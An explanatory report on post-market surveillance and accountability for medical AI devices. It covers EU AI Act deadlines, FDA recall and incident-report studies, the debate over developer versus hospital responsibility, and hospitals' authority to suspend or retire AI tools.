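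The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July, postponed the high-risk duties. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The August 2028 date applies to AI in medical devices.

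Even then, many devices will be exempt, because the Act doesn't apply to systems already on the market until their makers significantly change the design. Upgrading an X-ray machine wouldn't end the exemption, because it doesn't change the AI's design. The date or the duties could change again, because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI.

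The Act will also require hospitals that use high-risk systems to monitor them, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend a system and tell the supplier if they have reason to think it is dangerous. Six months of logs is enough to investigate a sudden jump in flags, but not missed cancers, which may take two or three years to appear.

| Rules | What the AI's maker must record or report | What the hospital must record or report | Would they reveal the Aberdeen upgrade? |
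|---|---|---|---|
| US | Complaints, deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Deaths and serious injuries | Only if someone noticed and reported it |
| UK | Incidents, feedback and performance over the device's life | The AI's version and installation dates | Not from the register, but probably if staff followed the college's guidance |
| EU device law | Serious incidents, and rises in less serious ones | Depends on the country | Possibly, if enough hospitals complained |
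| EU AI Act, from August 2028 | Logs and a monitoring plan as well | Logs, and any risk that leads it to suspend the system | The logs could show the jump, but someone would have to look |

None of these regimes clearly requires the X-ray company to warn the AI company before an upgrade. A warning would be the simplest remedy, because everyone would then know when to check the threshold.

### Product recalls and incident reports

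A product recall is a company's correction or withdrawal of a device, not a request for a woman to return for further tests. Lee, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 950 devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6%) a total of 182 times, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

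Recalls within a year suggest that regulators authorised some devices with problems that ordinary use soon exposed. However, the 6% is not a failure rate, because faults are more likely to be found in widely used devices, and a device with no recalls may be safe, little used or poorly monitored.

In *More than algorithms*, Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events involving machine-learning devices reported to the FDA. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Mistakes in using the device accounted for 7%, but were about four times as likely to harm a patient as faults in the device. Both results fit the view that working conditions cause many failures, although people may find a bad image easier to recognise and report than a bad prediction.

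Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 108 might involve the AI and that 148 contained too little information to tell.

The reports are also concentrated in very few products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* covers 943 reports about devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, and more than 98% of those reports concerned fewer than five devices. The hundreds of other devices in the study had fewer than 20 reports between them, too few to be a believable count of their errors.

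The numbers may be low because radiologists who find a cancer that the AI missed see an ordinary difficult case rather than a device malfunction. The FDA's database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a reporting rate from it.

In August 2026, ECRI began collecting reports of AI errors through a free, confidential network that it has run for other devices since 1972. ECRI says the US has no central system for counting wrong outputs from clinical AI or tracking how often they reach patients. In a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The share who were unsure is the most worrying result because people in these roles would be expected to know.

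### Where the 9% figure comes from

*A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024) examined the FDA's public documents on 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 9.0% contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. People sometimes cite this figure as the share of AI tools registered in the US that have a surveillance plan.

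This finding is narrower than the claim, because a company may monitor its device without saying so in a document written for approval, and every manufacturer has to handle complaints and report serious incidents. A company that plans a study may also never finish it. The figure is good evidence that buyers can rarely learn from the FDA's documents how a company will check its product, but it doesn't show how many companies check theirs.

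In ECRI's survey, 9% of respondents, about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This figure is separate from the 9% for surveillance plans.

### Should developers or hospitals answer for failures?

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The agency proposes to judge risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, according to Katten (2026). Software that drafts a letter for a doctor to check would rank low on both, and software that orders a drug by itself would rank high.

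FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* invited comments until 19 October and stated that it was not even draft guidance. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency received hundreds of comments. No device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way when MedTech Dive covered the paper, so the argument is about future rules.

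Groups representing doctors and hospitals told the FDA that developers should be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices, because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, which lobbies for telehealth providers, also called for manufacturer accountability and pre-approved update plans (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

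Their argument is strong for anything that happens inside the product. A hospital can't inspect or retrain a commercial model, and often can't tell when the supplier has changed it. The developer also sells to many hospitals, so it can test an update once for all of them.

The argument for making developers responsible for monitoring is weaker for failures that begin in the hospital. The developer doesn't know that a clinic has bought a new camera, that a ward has changed its standard blood tests, or that nurses are ignoring alerts. In Aberdeen, the AI's maker needed the programme's own examinations to set new thresholds. Making developers responsible without giving them such data would encourage them to promise monitoring they can't do.

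Hospitals have the data to monitor clinical AI but may lack the staff. In comments to the FDA, the American Hospital Association (2025) asked for risk-based monitoring standards for vendors and developers. It also asked the agency to address resource problems that could limit adoption at rural hospitals and those that serve poorer patients, as 24x7 reports. These hospitals probably need monitoring most, since their equipment is more likely to be old and their patients are more likely to differ from those in the developer's tests.

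Generative devices may add another company to the dispute over who must monitor, because a device maker can build its product on a larger supplier's general model. Katten notes that the FDA's paper also raises the question of monitoring that model. If the supplier replaces it, the device maker, like the hospital, may not expect the change. The Royal College of Radiologists found a similar problem with platforms that run several companies' AI tools. Its guidance does not settle who must produce surveillance data for these platforms and leaves the hospital to ask the supplier.

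Each duty could sensibly go to whoever learns of the problem first. Equipment makers would announce upgrades, AI developers would test new versions and supply new thresholds, and hospitals would count flags and missing results. Hospitals would still have to cover the cost of their share. Large hospitals could use their contracts to demand help from suppliers, but a rural hospital has little bargaining power, so it would probably need a regulator to make that help a condition of sale.

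### Targeted surveillance or stricter approval?

Coleman and Pencina argue for monitoring some devices closely after sale instead of demanding much more evidence beforehand. Coleman works at the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank that favours market-based health policy, and Pencina is chief data scientist at Duke Health. They say more testing before sale would repeat work the FDA already does, delay useful devices, and still miss problems that appear only after months of use. They add that expensive rules would favour rich hospitals over small ones.

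One proposal would limit extra surveillance to devices that can give different outputs for the same input and could cause real harm. Some of these devices would undergo the manufacturer's original tests again, at intervals that lengthen if the results stay stable. For others, hospitals would collect data on errors and safety events during use. A shared registry would then compare combined results from hospitals with the same device, without revealing individual patients' records.

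Participation would be voluntary, but Coleman and Pencina think manufacturers would join out of fear of lawsuits. US courts may shield a manufacturer if it has explained a device's risks to the doctor who chose it, but Coleman and Pencina argue that this protection would not apply to complex AI whose risks a doctor can't fully assess.

The proposal does not adequately cover problems like Aberdeen's. A fixed mammography model always gives the same image the same score, so it would probably count as predictable and get no extra surveillance. Repeating the original tests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the stored test images come from the old X-ray software. The registry would be much more likely to reveal it, but only if it included fixed models and recorded which equipment each hospital used.

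Surveillance also finds harm only after patients have been exposed to it, and its value depends on what is already known when it begins. Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only three of 1,357 authorised devices to trials that mainly measured patient outcomes, so lighter approval would leave much for surveillance to find. A voluntary scheme may attract the hospitals and companies that already monitor well.

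In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the FDA's two measures of risk but warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access or discourage investment. ArentFox Schiff argues that regulating AI throughout its life is creating barriers for new companies and concentrating the market.

Coleman and Pencina are right that no test before sale could have covered an X-ray upgrade that didn't yet exist. But a regulator could require a developer to show, before sale, how a hospital would detect such a change and get a new threshold. That would cost much less than a large trial and would make surveillance more likely to work.

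### Who can switch a system off

Regulators are usually too slow to stop a failure on the day it happens. A supplier can withdraw a product or disable a hosted one, but it may not know about a problem at a particular hospital. In practice, the hospital has to act first, as the University of Michigan did when it turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020.

Schabacker urged hospitals to decide who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management separates three decisions: overriding the device immediately, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use. A nurse or radiologist has to be able to override it without asking permission. Whoever can suspend it has to be reachable at night and protected from blame for a false alarm. Returning it to use should depend on evidence that the problem is fixed, which may take much longer to gather than the evidence that justified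 stopping.

The radiologists' guidance allows a tool to be suspended temporarily while staff review a problem. The suspension can be partial, as in the guidance's hypothetical case of an AI tool that moved urgent head scans up the radiologists' list. It was not approved for children, so a scan showing a child's brain bleed waited several hours. The department kept the tool for adults and moved all children's head scans to the top of the list.

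Devices also need a plan for retirement. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum's draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (April 2026) makes "sunsetting", or retiring a device, the last step in its life cycle.

Authority to switch off an AI system is little use if the hospital can no longer manage without it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI cut radiologists' screen reading by 44%. A programme that reduced its staff to match would face almost 80% more reading if it switched the AI off, so it would have to delay women's results or keep using a system it no longer trusted.
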